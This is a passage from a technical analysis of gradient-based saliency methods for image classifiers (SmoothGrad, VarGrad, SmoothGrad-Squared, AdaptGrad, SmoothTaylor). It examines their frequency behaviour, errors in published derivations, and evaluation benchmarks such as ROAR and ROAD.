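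The noise in SmoothGrad damps high frequencies in how the score varies with the pixel values. This is not the same as removing grain, which was measured earlier by spatial frequency, a property of a picture. Let x₁ and x₂ be neighboring pixels. The score x₁ − x₂ has the map (1, −1), which alternates as fast as a picture can, but SmoothGrad leaves the map unchanged at every noise level because the score is linear. The score sin(10(x₁ + x₂)) has a uniform map, (10, 10), at the input (0, 0), and noise with σ = 0.5 reduces both entries to less than a billionth.

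Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against confusing the two kinds of frequency, but they report that features with fine spatial detail also tend to have high frequencies along the pixel values. The follow-up paper, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, supports this link with the kernel argument described earlier.

### The band that SmoothGrad passes

The slope of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency. If two waves have the same height in the score, the faster one dominates the raw gradient. Gaussian noise then multiplies each wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), as in the earlier sine example. Together, the two steps multiply a wave by

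ω exp(−σ²ω²/2)

This factor is small for very slow waves, largest at ω = 1/σ, and close to zero for very fast ones. Engineers call such an operation a band-pass filter. The table gives the SmoothGrad value at x = 0 for three waves of equal height:

| Score | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.88 |
| sin(5x) | 5 | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| sin(20x) | 20 | 2.7 | 0.00 |

A different wave has the highest score in each column. If the three scores belonged to three pixels of one image, the saliency map would highlight a different pixel at each noise level.

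Changing the noise level can even reverse the sign of an attribution. The score sin(x) − 0.2 sin(10x) has a slope of −1 at x = 0, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives 0.88 there. Raising x from 0 to 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01, while raising it from 0 to 1 increases the score by 0.95. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the attributions of some pixels in a ResNet50 have opposite signs without noise and at a noise level of 0.5.

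The lower edge of the band comes from differentiation and is present in the raw map too, so the word "band" can mislead. Adding noise only removes fast waves. A map with little noise therefore still contains the slow waves that dominate a map with more noise, and no single σ isolates the fast ones. Subtracting a SmoothGrad map with a large σ from one with a small σ would come closer to isolating a band.

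With several features, the damping depends on the wave's total squared frequency, ω₁² + … + ω_d², while the derivative with respect to pixel i multiplies the amplitude only by ωᵢ. A pixel's saliency can therefore nearly vanish because the score oscillates quickly in other pixels. For example, the score x₁cos(20x₂) is linear in x₁, and the raw saliency of x₁ at the input (1, 0) is 1. With σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad gives 0.0003 because noise in x₂ flips the sign of the slope in x₁ across samples, so the slopes nearly cancel when averaged.

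How much each pixel value changes over one wavelength depends on how the wave is spread over the image. At σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the most favored wavelength is 2πσ, or about 0.63. If only one pixel changes, that is more than half the way from black to white. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image, each value changes by only about 0.4 gray levels. Noise that looks heavy can therefore preserve some very fine structure in the network's response to coordinated changes.

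Mehrpanah and colleagues base their derivation on what they call a strong assumption, that the network responds linearly to the distribution of noisy inputs. The assumption adds no restriction here, because the average of any function, even a nonlinear one, is linear in the distribution it is taken over.

### Only the odd part of the score

Around the input x, any score is the sum of an even part, which has the same value at x + t and x − t, and an odd part, which has opposite values there. Mehrpanah and colleagues remark that a gradient averaged over symmetric noise depends only on the odd part. The even part's slopes at x + t and x − t are opposite, so they cancel.

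The derivative series shows the same thing, because it contains only odd-order derivatives of the score, and at x these depend only on the score's odd part.

With many features, the restriction is tighter than the remark suggests. Gaussian noise is symmetric in each feature separately, so a term contributes to the saliency of feature i only if it is odd in that feature and even in every other one. For example, the score x₁x₂x₃ is odd around (0, 0, 0), but its SmoothGrad map at that point is zero everywhere at every noise level.

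Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this a problem because an attribution should reflect a feature's whole contribution. But the raw gradient has the same limitation, as does any map that gives each feature one signed number for a linear prediction. If the score is x², for example, moving in either direction from zero raises it equally, so neither sign would be right. Squared gradients do respond to the even part, which is one argument for SmoothGrad-Squared. The mean squared gradient of x² at zero is 4σ².

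### Squared gradients keep the fast waves

The same paper states that SmoothGrad-Squared is a band-pass filter too. Its Equation 4, rewritten for ω in radians, says that a wave contributes in proportion to ω² exp(−2σ²ω²), so fast waves should disappear. A single sine wave is enough to test this. For S = sin(ωx) at x = 0, the squared gradient of a noisy copy is ω²cos²(ωε), which equals ω²(1 + cos(2ωε))/2. Averaging over the noise gives

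SmoothGrad-Squared = ω²(1 + exp(−2σ²ω²))/2

The published formula contains the exponential but not the 1. For a fast wave the exponential vanishes and ω²/2 remains, however strong the noise. With σ = 0.5:

| Score | SmoothGrad² | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | Equation 4, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| sin(5x) | 0.05 | 12.45 | 12.50 | 0.00009 |
| sin(20x) | 0.00 | 200 | 200 | 0.00 |

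The fastest wave contributes most, although the formula predicts that it contributes nothing. The table also shows that SmoothGrad removes the fast waves, while VarGrad acts as a high-pass filter and keeps them. SmoothGrad-Squared is the sum of the two.

The mistake is in Appendix A.3. The mean squared gradient is the integral of (S′√p)², where p is the density of the noisy copies. The appendix instead computes the spectrum of g, the convolution of S′ with √p, and Equations 33 and 34 treat this convolution as equal to the product S′√p. The spectrum of the product is the convolution of the two functions' spectra, so the noise spreads each wave over nearby frequencies without removing it. Convolving the functions themselves would multiply their spectra, which would let the noise damp fast waves.

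The formula also seems wrong because it depends on the score only through its power spectrum. Shifting a function sideways does not change its power spectrum, so the formula would give the same map for every input.

In SmoothGrad-Squared, more noise makes the map vary less from one input to the next without suppressing high frequencies. For a sine wave of frequency ω, the value at input x is ω²(1 + cos(2ωx)exp(−2σ²ω²))/2, which oscillates around ω²/2 as x changes. Increasing the noise level σ shrinks the oscillation but doesn't change this average.

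Mehrpanah and colleagues use the faulty formula to prove that two SmoothGrad-Squared maps with different σ can rank the same pixels in opposite orders. In their example, the faster of two waves ranks first at low noise and second at high noise. Under the correct formula, the faster wave always ranks first when both are centered at zero, so the order never reverses. Their conclusion is still true, because the order does reverse for sin(x₁) + sin(5x₂) at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = π/10, where the second wave is at its peak and has no slope. The map's values there are 1 and 0 without noise, and 0.99 and 4.9 with σ = 0.1. More noise therefore raises the faster feature's rank in this example, whereas it lowers it in the published argument.

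The 2025 follow-up, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off*, restates the band-pass result for the average gradient, where the result holds. It does not cover squared gradients, which are covered in the earlier paper.

### Choosing σ by matching spectra

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the σ whose filter best matches the spectrum of the score. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two curves regardless of their overall size. Nobody can compute the spectrum of a large network directly, so they use their formula for squared gradients to replace it with something measurable:

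similarity ∝ σ^(5/2) × SmoothGrad-Squared

For a single wave, this quantity keeps rising with σ when it is computed from the correct value of SmoothGrad-Squared at x = 0. Following the rule would therefore mean adding as much noise as possible, whatever the wave's frequency. If Equation 4 were right, the quantity would peak at σ = 0.79/ω, and the frequency could be calculated from the peak.

Real networks do produce a maximum, at σ = 0.5 for one of the paper's example images. To measure similarity, Mehrpanah and colleagues mix the image with noise in proportions that depend on σ, rather than only adding noise. A larger σ therefore also fades the image, which probably contributes to the maximum. The maximum is where squared gradients start to shrink faster than σ^(−5/2). It may be a useful place to stop, but it doesn't show that two spectra match.

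The scale of σ also involves a judgment. As the noise increased, the entropy of ResNet50's predictions, a measure of the network's uncertainty, first rose as expected. Entropy then leveled off on Food101, a set of food photographs, and fell on ImageNet, where the network became more confident about images that were mostly noise. The paper sets the largest permitted noise just before entropy stops rising and calls it σ = 1.

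The second proposal from Mehrpanah and colleagues, SpectralLens, avoids choosing a single σ by averaging SmoothGrad-Squared over noise levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This averages squared gradients over neighborhoods of many sizes. They describe it as combining frequency bands, which is less accurate because SmoothGrad-Squared does not separate bands. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the σ at which each pixel's squared gradient is largest, which they interpret as the pixel's frequency. For sin(ωx) at x = 0, that σ is 0 for every ω, so ArgLens could not distinguish a slow wave from a fast one.

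The methods can still be useful even if the theory behind them is wrong. The paper tested them with two scores. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the probability of the predicted class, so a low score is good. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a high score is good. The deletion scores on ImageNet were:

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
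|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, σ = 10% of the range | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, same σ | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ chosen per image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The old rule of thumb did better than both proposals on ResNet50 but worse than both on the vision transformer. On the transformer, choosing σ per image also raised the insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the per-image choice adapted well to Food101 too. The results support adjusting σ for each network and dataset, but no single rule did best in every case.

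The gap between SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared is harder to interpret because the paper ranked pixels by signed values for SmoothGrad. It also negated those values because of a minus sign in its formula, but that sign comes only from the notation and does not reverse the average gradient. For example, the average gradient of 3x is 3 at any noise level. Squaring removes the sign and also changes what remains after averaging. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of SmoothGrad would have separated these two effects.

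### Noisy pixels outside the valid range

The usual σ also pushes some pixel values out of the valid range, the problem that motivated AdaptGrad. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* by adding noise of 20% of the pixel range to 1,000 ImageNet images. On average, 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the range, and every image had some.

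AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = hᵢ / (√2 erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here hᵢ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is the share of noisy values that should stay in range. At the recommended c = 0.95, the formula divides hᵢ by 2.24. This is slightly stricter than intended, since dividing by 1.96 would keep at least 95% in range. A mid-gray pixel gets noise of 22% of the range, and a pure black or white pixel gets none.

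In the series of derivatives, the first correction to a map changes from (σ²/2)Δ∇S to a sum of the second derivatives of ∇S with respect to each feature, weighted by σᵢ²/2. Black and white pixels contribute nothing to this sum. The map at one input is still the gradient of a smoothed score, but the smoothing depends on the image, so maps of different images are no longer gradients of the same smoothed function.

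Zhou and colleagues show cleaner and more detailed pictures with AdaptGrad, but their measurements do not establish that out-of-range values cause the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad's noise level averages 11%, little more than half the level used for the SmoothGrad maps in the comparison. The comparison does not include SmoothGrad at 11%, which would have been a natural control.

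Their main score, sparseness, is also a doubtful measure of grain, because it ranks the raw gradient above SmoothGrad even though SmoothGrad visibly removes speckle. On VGG16, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, the raw gradient 0.542 and SmoothGrad 0.533, and the order was the same on Inception v3 and ResNet50. They acknowledge that such scores assess the maps only indirectly, that c is still chosen empirically, and that limiting the noise by the nearer end of the range may leave more of the gradient's own fluctuation in the map.

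### Tuning σ for each image

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that σ can be too small, since averaging has no effect if all the noisy copies stay in the linear region around the image. The size of this region varies from image to image, so they argue that σ should too.

They tested this on SmoothTaylor, their combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For each noisy copy z, it multiplies the gradient at z by x − z, feature by feature, and then averages the products. Because x − z is just the noise with its sign reversed, Stein's lemma gives the limit for many copies:

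SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = −σ² ∂²S_σ/∂xᵢ²

SmoothTaylor therefore measures the curvature of the smoothed score along each feature rather than its slope. Its map is the diagonal of the SmoothHess matrix multiplied by −σ², which is zero for a linear score. For the score 3x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 2), with σ = 0.5, SmoothTaylor gives (0, −0.5), while the raw gradient map is (7, 4). The SmoothTaylor paper derives the method from a first-order Taylor expansion and does not mention that it measures curvature.

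Goh and colleagues used 100 to 200 copies, and much of what their maps show may be sampling error. If a pixel's gradient hardly depends on that pixel's own noise, the error is about σ√(SmoothGrad-Squared/N), where N is the number of copies. When all the copies lie within a single linear region, the true value is zero and the map is only raw derivatives multiplied by random numbers. Their evaluation ranks 15 × 15 pixel windows by average absolute value, so even a map of pure sampling error would rank them roughly as SmoothGrad-Squared does.

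The effect of σ was clear in any case. The evaluation replaces the highest-ranked windows with random values and measures the area under the curve of the falling score, so lower is better. On 1,000 ImageNet images with 100 copies each, the results were:

| σ | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
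| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

These noise levels apply to normalized images. Under the usual ImageNet normalization, values run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so the best levels, 0.3 and 0.5, correspond to 6 to 11% of the range. That is close to the lower end of the noise levels recommended in 2017.

Adaptive noising searches for the best σ for each image in up to 20 steps. With 150 copies, it lowered the area from the best fixed level's 21.19 to 19.55 on DenseNet121, and from 20.79 to 19.30 on ResNet152. But the search minimizes the same score that the paper reports. Picking the best of several noisy measurements for each image lowers the average even when σ makes no difference, so part of the gain comes from the selection itself.

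Goh and colleagues also used a measure of the map's graininess as the search target. The maps became smoother, but the area rose to 22.14 and 22.52, worse than with a fixed σ of 0.3. Evidently, the noise level that gives the cleanest picture differs from the one that best identifies the pixels the score depends on.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) chooses the noise level σ from the network's scores, without using the explanation. For each image, it finds the largest σ at which the average score of noisy copies is at least 95% of the original score, using ten copies per trial. The paper uses this rule to set the endpoint of a path in its method, Reveal-IG, but the rule would also suit SmoothGrad, since it limits the neighborhood to inputs that the network still classifies in roughly the same way. However, a steady average score does not guarantee steady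 gradients. The score 1 + 0.1 sin(50x) has an average of 1 at x = 0 for every σ, so the rule would permit any amount of noise, even though modest noise erases the slope of 5 there.

### How much real maps change

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how sensitive explanations are to settings that users often choose by habit. They used 1,735 ImageNet images and four classifiers: a GoogLeNet, a ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each. For SmoothGrad, they compared maps at σ = 0.2 with maps of the same images at 0.1 and 0.3.

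The ordinary networks' maps changed considerably more than the adversarially trained networks' maps. The average rank correlation between maps was 2.5 times as high for the adversarially trained GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. This fits the frequency analysis, because a score with few fast waves gives much the same map at any moderate σ. In the image where the two ResNets differed most, more noise made the ordinary network's map grainier, contrary to the usual expectation. With a fixed number of copies, a larger σ can also increase sampling error, which would make the map grainier. Repeating the maps at σ = 0.2 with fresh noise would show how much of the measured change is due to σ itself.

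Bansal and colleagues also kept σ at 0.15 and raised the number of copies from 50 to 800. The SmoothGrad map of the ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the raw gradient of the adversarially trained one, with structural similarity up to 1.4 times as high as before smoothing. They warn that smoothing can make two very different classifiers look alike. Some of this increase is expected, because removing speckle from one map brings it closer to any map without speckle, and both networks classified all these images correctly. But the warning applies to anyone who takes a clean SmoothGrad map as a sign that the network itself is smooth. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was right on 56% of ImageNet validation images and the ordinary one on 76%, so the two networks compute substantially different things despite their similar maps.

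## Do higher-order terms make better maps? The experiments

Seo and colleagues explained the benefit of noise by the higher-order derivatives that averaging adds, whereas the frequency analysis explains it by what averaging removes. They conjectured that higher-order derivatives may be correlated with sensible explanations, because SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps look better than raw gradients and have formulas that contain such derivatives. They supported this with sample images from one network and called direct computation of their series "numerically intractable".

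The conjecture is ambiguous about what should correlate with what. It could mean that methods whose formulas contain higher-order derivatives explain better than methods without them. But this version separates very few methods, because almost any method that uses gradients away from the input, such as Integrated Gradients, has such a formula. A more useful version is that adding the higher-order derivatives at the input x to the raw gradient improves the map. One could test this by computing the leading terms, adding them, and measuring faithfulness before and after.

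### Computing the leading terms

SmoothGrad depends only on sums over combinations of features, and one can estimate these sums without listing every term. Seo and colleagues called the series intractable because the number of combinations grows quickly with the order and each combination needs its own derivative, but those reasons apply only if one computes the derivatives one at a time.

Let v be a list of random signs, +1 or −1 for each feature. Along the line x + tv, the score's second derivative at t = 0 is vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian. Averaging over random v cancels the products of different entries and leaves the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal, which is the Laplacian. This method is called random trace estimation. Differentiating vᵀHv with respect to the features and then averaging gives the gradient of the Laplacian, the part of SmoothGrad's first correction that seemed infeasible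 to compute.

The earlier score 3x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 2) shows the steps. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) give vᵀHv = 10 and −6, which average to 2, the correct Laplacian. The gradients of vᵀHv are (2, 4) and (2, −4), which average to (2, 0). Multiplying by σ²/2 with σ = 0.5 gives (0.25, 0), exactly what SmoothGrad adds to the raw map.

VarGrad's leading term can be computed using only Hessian-vector products Hv, which give the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Singla and colleagues used these products, citing Pearlmutter's 1994 result that computing one takes the same time as computing a gradient. Averaged over the directions v, the square of the i-th entry of Hv equals the squared length of row i of the Hessian. In the example, the two directions give (4, 6) and (−4, 2), so the squares average to (16, 20). Multiplying by σ² gives the 4 and 5 found earlier.

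Repeating backpropagation for each further order soon requires a lot of computation. Taylor-mode differentiation avoids this by passing short polynomials in t through the network instead of single numbers, so that each layer turns the coefficients of its input into the coefficients of its output. The computation grows roughly with the square of the highest order. Random signs work only for the first correction, because their fourth moment is 1 and the Gaussian's is 3. If v is instead Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the coefficient of t² in ∇S(x + tv) averages to the first correction in the SmoothGrad series, the coefficient of t⁴ to the next, and so on. The directions are the same noise vectors that SmoothGrad draws, and the method splits each noisy copy's gradient into its orders.

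"Intractable" is therefore too strong for the leading terms of a smooth network, and Hessian-vector products already existed in 2018. The estimates do have sampling error. In the example, each random direction gives an estimate of +0.5 or −0.5 for the x₂ correction, whose true value is zero, and averaging 50 directions leaves a standard error of 0.07. Even the exact terms don't add up to SmoothGrad at noise levels where the series fails.

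For a ReLU classifier, the higher-order terms are zero before the softmax, and after it they come only from the softmax. Singla and colleagues could therefore decompose the Hessian of the loss exactly. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has a Hessian with nearly 23 billion entries, but with 1,000 classes at most 1,000 of its eigenvalues are nonzero, so they worked with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix instead. The calculation for a ResNet-50 took about 4.2 seconds on a 2017 graphics card. Most of the other experiments relevant to the conjecture are less direct and compare finished maps.

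### Adding the Hessian to an explanation

Singla and colleagues came closest to testing derivatives themselves. They asked which change Δ to the input would raise the loss the most, and used the sizes of its entries as the saliency map. With g for the gradient of the loss, the second-order version maximizes

g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ‖Δ‖²

where the last term keeps the change small. Leaving out the Hessian gives Δ = g/(2λ), the raw gradient up to scale. Including it gives

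Δ = (2λI − H)⁻¹g

which magnifies the parts of the gradient that lie along directions of high curvature.

As described earlier, the two versions nearly agreed for confident predictions and often differed for unconfident ones. The same pattern appeared in an SE-ResNet-50, a network with sigmoid units whose class scores are not piecewise linear. The choice of λ probably explains part of this pattern. The experiments used 2λ = L + 20, where L is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the solution multiplies the part of the gradient along an eigenvalue μ by 1/(20 + L − μ). The Hessian can therefore change the relative sizes of these parts by at most a factor of 1 + L/20, which is a 5% change when L = 1 and a sixfold change when L = 100. Confident predictions have little curvature, so they are closer to the L = 1 case.

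They conjectured that the second-order map is more faithful when the network is unsure, but they measured only how much the maps differed. Even if they had found a clear gain in faithfulness, it would not have applied to SmoothGrad, whose series contains no second derivatives of the score. It would have been more relevant to VarGrad, whose leading term comes from the Hessian.

The cleaner pictures in their paper came instead from a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of Δ, set so that typically at least three quarters of the pixels became exactly zero. In the version without the Hessian, the exact solution subtracts a constant from the size of every gradient entry and sets entries whose size is below the constant to zero. The order of the remaining pixels doesn't change. Singla and colleagues judged these first-order maps more coherent than those of existing methods too, so a map can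 look cleaner without higher-order derivatives.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), replaces the pixels a method ranks highest with the average color, in every training and test image. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered images. If the method found the important pixels, the retrained network should do badly.

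Retraining the network after deleting pixels addresses a flaw in simpler deletion tests, where a network may fail because it has never seen images with missing pixels rather than because the images lack information. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained one still reached 63.5%. They also used artificial data in which only four of 16 features mattered, and removed the useless features first. Without retraining, the model quickly got worse, while a retrained model lost no accuracy until they started removing the useful features.

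They compared 18 rankings on three datasets, with five training runs for each combination of ranking and share of removed pixels. The table gives percent accuracy on Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (food photographs). Lower accuracy is better for the method. The networks reached 66.7% and 84.5% on unaltered images.

| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, without the top 50% | Birdsnap, without the top 90% | Food-101, without the top 50% | Food-101, without the top 90% |
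|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1 | 38.1 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 56.3 | 44.3 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Raw gradient | 58.3 | 56.1 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 33.0 | 12.4 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 33.2 | 9.2 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared were far better than everything else, while SmoothGrad was worse than the raw gradient and worse than chance. The conjecture doesn't easily explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad performed so differently, since they are the two methods that Seo and colleagues singled out for having higher-order derivatives.

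Oddly, the network kept almost its full accuracy when the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed, so the lowest-ranked tenth must have contained nearly all the information needed for classification. The highest-ranked tenth was about equally useful. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top tenth of pixels, accuracy on Birdsnap was 64.6% with SmoothGrad's ranking, 55.0% with VarGrad's, and 37.2% with a random ranking.

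The sign of the derivatives explains this pattern. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed SmoothGrad values, which puts the most negative derivatives at the bottom, though these may matter as much as the positive ones. Removing the "top 90%" then leaves some of the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. Ranking by the absolute value of the average would have been a fairer comparison.

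Discarding the gradient's sign does not explain VarGrad's success. Squaring a single raw gradient without noise brought it only slightly above the random ranking. Averaging the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image improved the ranking much more. This average is SmoothGrad-Squared, and subtracting the squared average gradient from it gives VarGrad. ROAR therefore supports using noise to find where derivatives are large. It gives no evidence about higher-order derivatives at the image, because none of the rankings measured them separately.

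### What the removal test rewards

Retraining creates a problem of its own, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) already warned that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how such cues enter the score. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. The information about the class in the altered image is

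I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where I measures shared information in bits and a vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the information in the remaining pixel values. The next is the class information in the mask, and the last corrects for it.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good method marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on that side. The mask alone determines the class, so it carries 1 bit and the pixel values add 0 bits. If the filler color makes the hole visible, anyone can read the mask off the image, and the correction is also 0. The retrained network then classifies every image correctly from the hole alone, so the test gives a good explanation the worst possible score.

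Their replacement, Remove and Debias (ROAD), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbors and adds a little noise, which makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Rong and colleagues introduced it partly because earlier tests gave contradictory rankings of Integrated Gradients and its two noise-averaged versions, depending on whether the tests removed the most or the least important pixels first. Leakage may also have helped the networks trained on only a tenth of the pixels, chosen by SmoothGrad's ranking, since the positions of those pixels could outline the bird. It did not stop accuracy from falling in the networks trained without VarGrad's top pixels.

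Song, Cha and Seo (the first author of the 2018 paper) raised a different objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). They blurred finished attribution maps with a Gaussian filter and reran the tests. Blurring uses neither the network nor the data, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, across nine maps, three datasets and three shares of removed pixels.

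They also constructed an extreme case with two pixels, in which the first pixel determines the class. A map marks one pixel or the other, depending on the network. A processing step then makes every map mark the first pixel. The new map is identical for all networks, so it explains none of them, but it earns a perfect score because removing the marked pixel destroys all the class information.

The theorem alone doesn't show that blurred maps are worse explanations. Blurring a grainy photograph adds no information about the scene either, but it can bring each pixel closer to its true brightness. A comparison of two random baselines is more damaging to the benchmark. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71.0% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28.2% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. With 90% of the pixels removed, the figures were 62.0%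 and 5.3%. A rectangle placed without using any information about the network or the image can therefore reduce accuracy about as drastically as VarGrad did on Birdsnap.

Removal tests favor compact masks, because scattered pixels are easier to guess from their neighbors than the contents of a large hole. Part of the advantage of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared must come from this bias, since they pick out whole objects while the other methods select pixels spread over the image. Song and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the noise methods themselves, because each noisy copy is a new query to the network and can add new information. It is still unknown how much of VarGrad's lead would remain against equally compact masks.

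### Scrambling the weights

The randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaces a network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, to check whether the maps change. The paper motivates the test with the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient, (w₁, w₂), changes whenever the weights do.

SmoothGrad also returns (w₁, w₂) for this function. VarGrad returns (0, 0) for every choice of weights, so it fails the test on the example that motivates the test. In a nonlinear network, the weights also affect the curvature, so VarGrad's output should change when the weights are randomized.

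*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that the maps from all those that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation changed with the weights. SmoothGrad adds noise to the inputs and doesn't alter the backward pass, so we would expect its maps to change too. In the earlier test by Yeh and colleagues, whether smoothing helped depended on whether the maps kept their signs. In the 2021 comparison, cumulative randomization greatly increased infidelity from the second or third layer onwards but hardly changed max-sensitivity.

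Whether a method passes also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that contained several objects and trained networks to classify by only one of them. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation, the best-known method to fail the original test, passed, as did the raw gradient. The test cannot confirm or rule out the conjecture, because derivatives of every order depend on the weights. If a noisy-gradient map changes after randomization, the change could come from higher-order derivatives or from ordinary slopes at nearby inputs.

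### Smoothing during training

Some recent work improves saliency maps without adding noise to the input. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* puts a Gaussian blur inside the network. After the first block of layers, the blur averages each feature map over neighboring positions, a small learned layer mixes the channels, and the network adds the result to the original features. The experiments compare ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with this blur.

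In the paper's theory, higher-order derivatives play the opposite role from the one in the conjecture. As discussed earlier, a map can be unstable when the second derivative is large, so the remedy is to reduce it. The paper derives this only for a single neuron with a smooth activation. Its experiments tested how training affects maps, but they did not measure curvature or test either the explanation based on derivatives or the usefulness of noise.

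On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the raw gradient maps much sparser, but it also made them change more relative to changes in the network's output. The blur reversed little of that increase on CIFAR-10 but more than half of it on a dataset of clothing images. Faithfulness, measured with ROAD on Imagenette, was 0.13 with both ordinary and adversarial training and rose to 0.19 with the blur. For Integrated Gradients, the blur lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.38.

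In a study with 65 graduate students who had worked in computer vision, 58% found the maps from the blurred network the easiest to understand, 27% preferred adversarial training alone, and 15% preferred ordinary training. The participants rated whether a map seemed sufficient and trustworthy, which doesn't test whether it was right. On Imagenette, accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with the added blur, so training this way to get a clearer map means accepting a much less accurate classifier.

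### Noise that moves the map

WassersteinGrad starts from a case in which averaging noisy gradients works poorly. Essafouri and colleagues asked which parts of the high-altitude wind field drove the rain that a model of France's weather predicted around Paris. Noise below 40% of the input range worsened the forecasts by less than 1% but moved the map's center of mass by an average of 10 to 15 km. When the model fed its own output back in to forecast five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 km.

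They attribute the movement partly to max-pooling, because a little noise can change which position in a window has the largest value and so receives the gradient. WassersteinGrad allows for this movement when it combines the noisy maps.

This mechanism also helps explain why SmoothGrad maps of photographs look less grainy, which the series and the Gaussian convolution left unexplained. Suppose the four positions in a pooling window have nearly equal values. The raw map gives the entire gradient to one of them, which produces the checkerboard pattern that Muzellec and colleagues found. With noise, each position has the largest value about a quarter of the time, so averaging spreads the gradient evenly over the window. Noise in the input then acts like a small blur, which removes speckle for a photograph but smears features whose exact location matters in a weather map.

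On 100 episodes of heavy rain, with 20 noisy copies each, SmoothGrad and VarGrad both scored 0.809 for faithfulness under ROAD. For forecasts five hours ahead, SmoothGrad scored 0.757, VarGrad 0.740 and WassersteinGrad 0.762, with standard errors of about 0.015, so the differences could easily be due to chance. WassersteinGrad was much more stable, with maps that rotated about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's when the input changed slightly. However, its maps were also the least sparse, and a diffuse map has fewer distinct features that can shift.

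The weather experiments test how best to combine noisy maps, and therefore how useful noise is, but they don't test the derivative account. They are still a counterexample to the idea that a noisy gradient is a correct map plus random error in each pixel. If that were true, a plain average would be the obvious way to combine the maps.

### Irrelevant features and softened gates

A year after the conjecture, the same six authors explained noisy maps differently. After the random-patch experiment described at the start, Kim and colleagues attributed the noise to irrelevant features that pass through ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on the full gradient whenever its input is above zero, whether a feature activates it barely or strongly.

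In this account, noise has an effect that doesn't depend on higher-order derivatives. As shown earlier, a ReLU unit with input z and noise of standard deviation s has an average slope of Φ(z/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If z is 2s, the average slope is 0.98, almost the same as without noise. If z is only 0.1s, the average slope falls from 1 to 0.54, so noise nearly halves the influence of a weakly active unit. Noise also raises the average slope of a unit at −0.1s from 0 to 0.46. Averaging therefore reduces the contribution of weak features that passed the ReLU, but lets in others that it had blocked.

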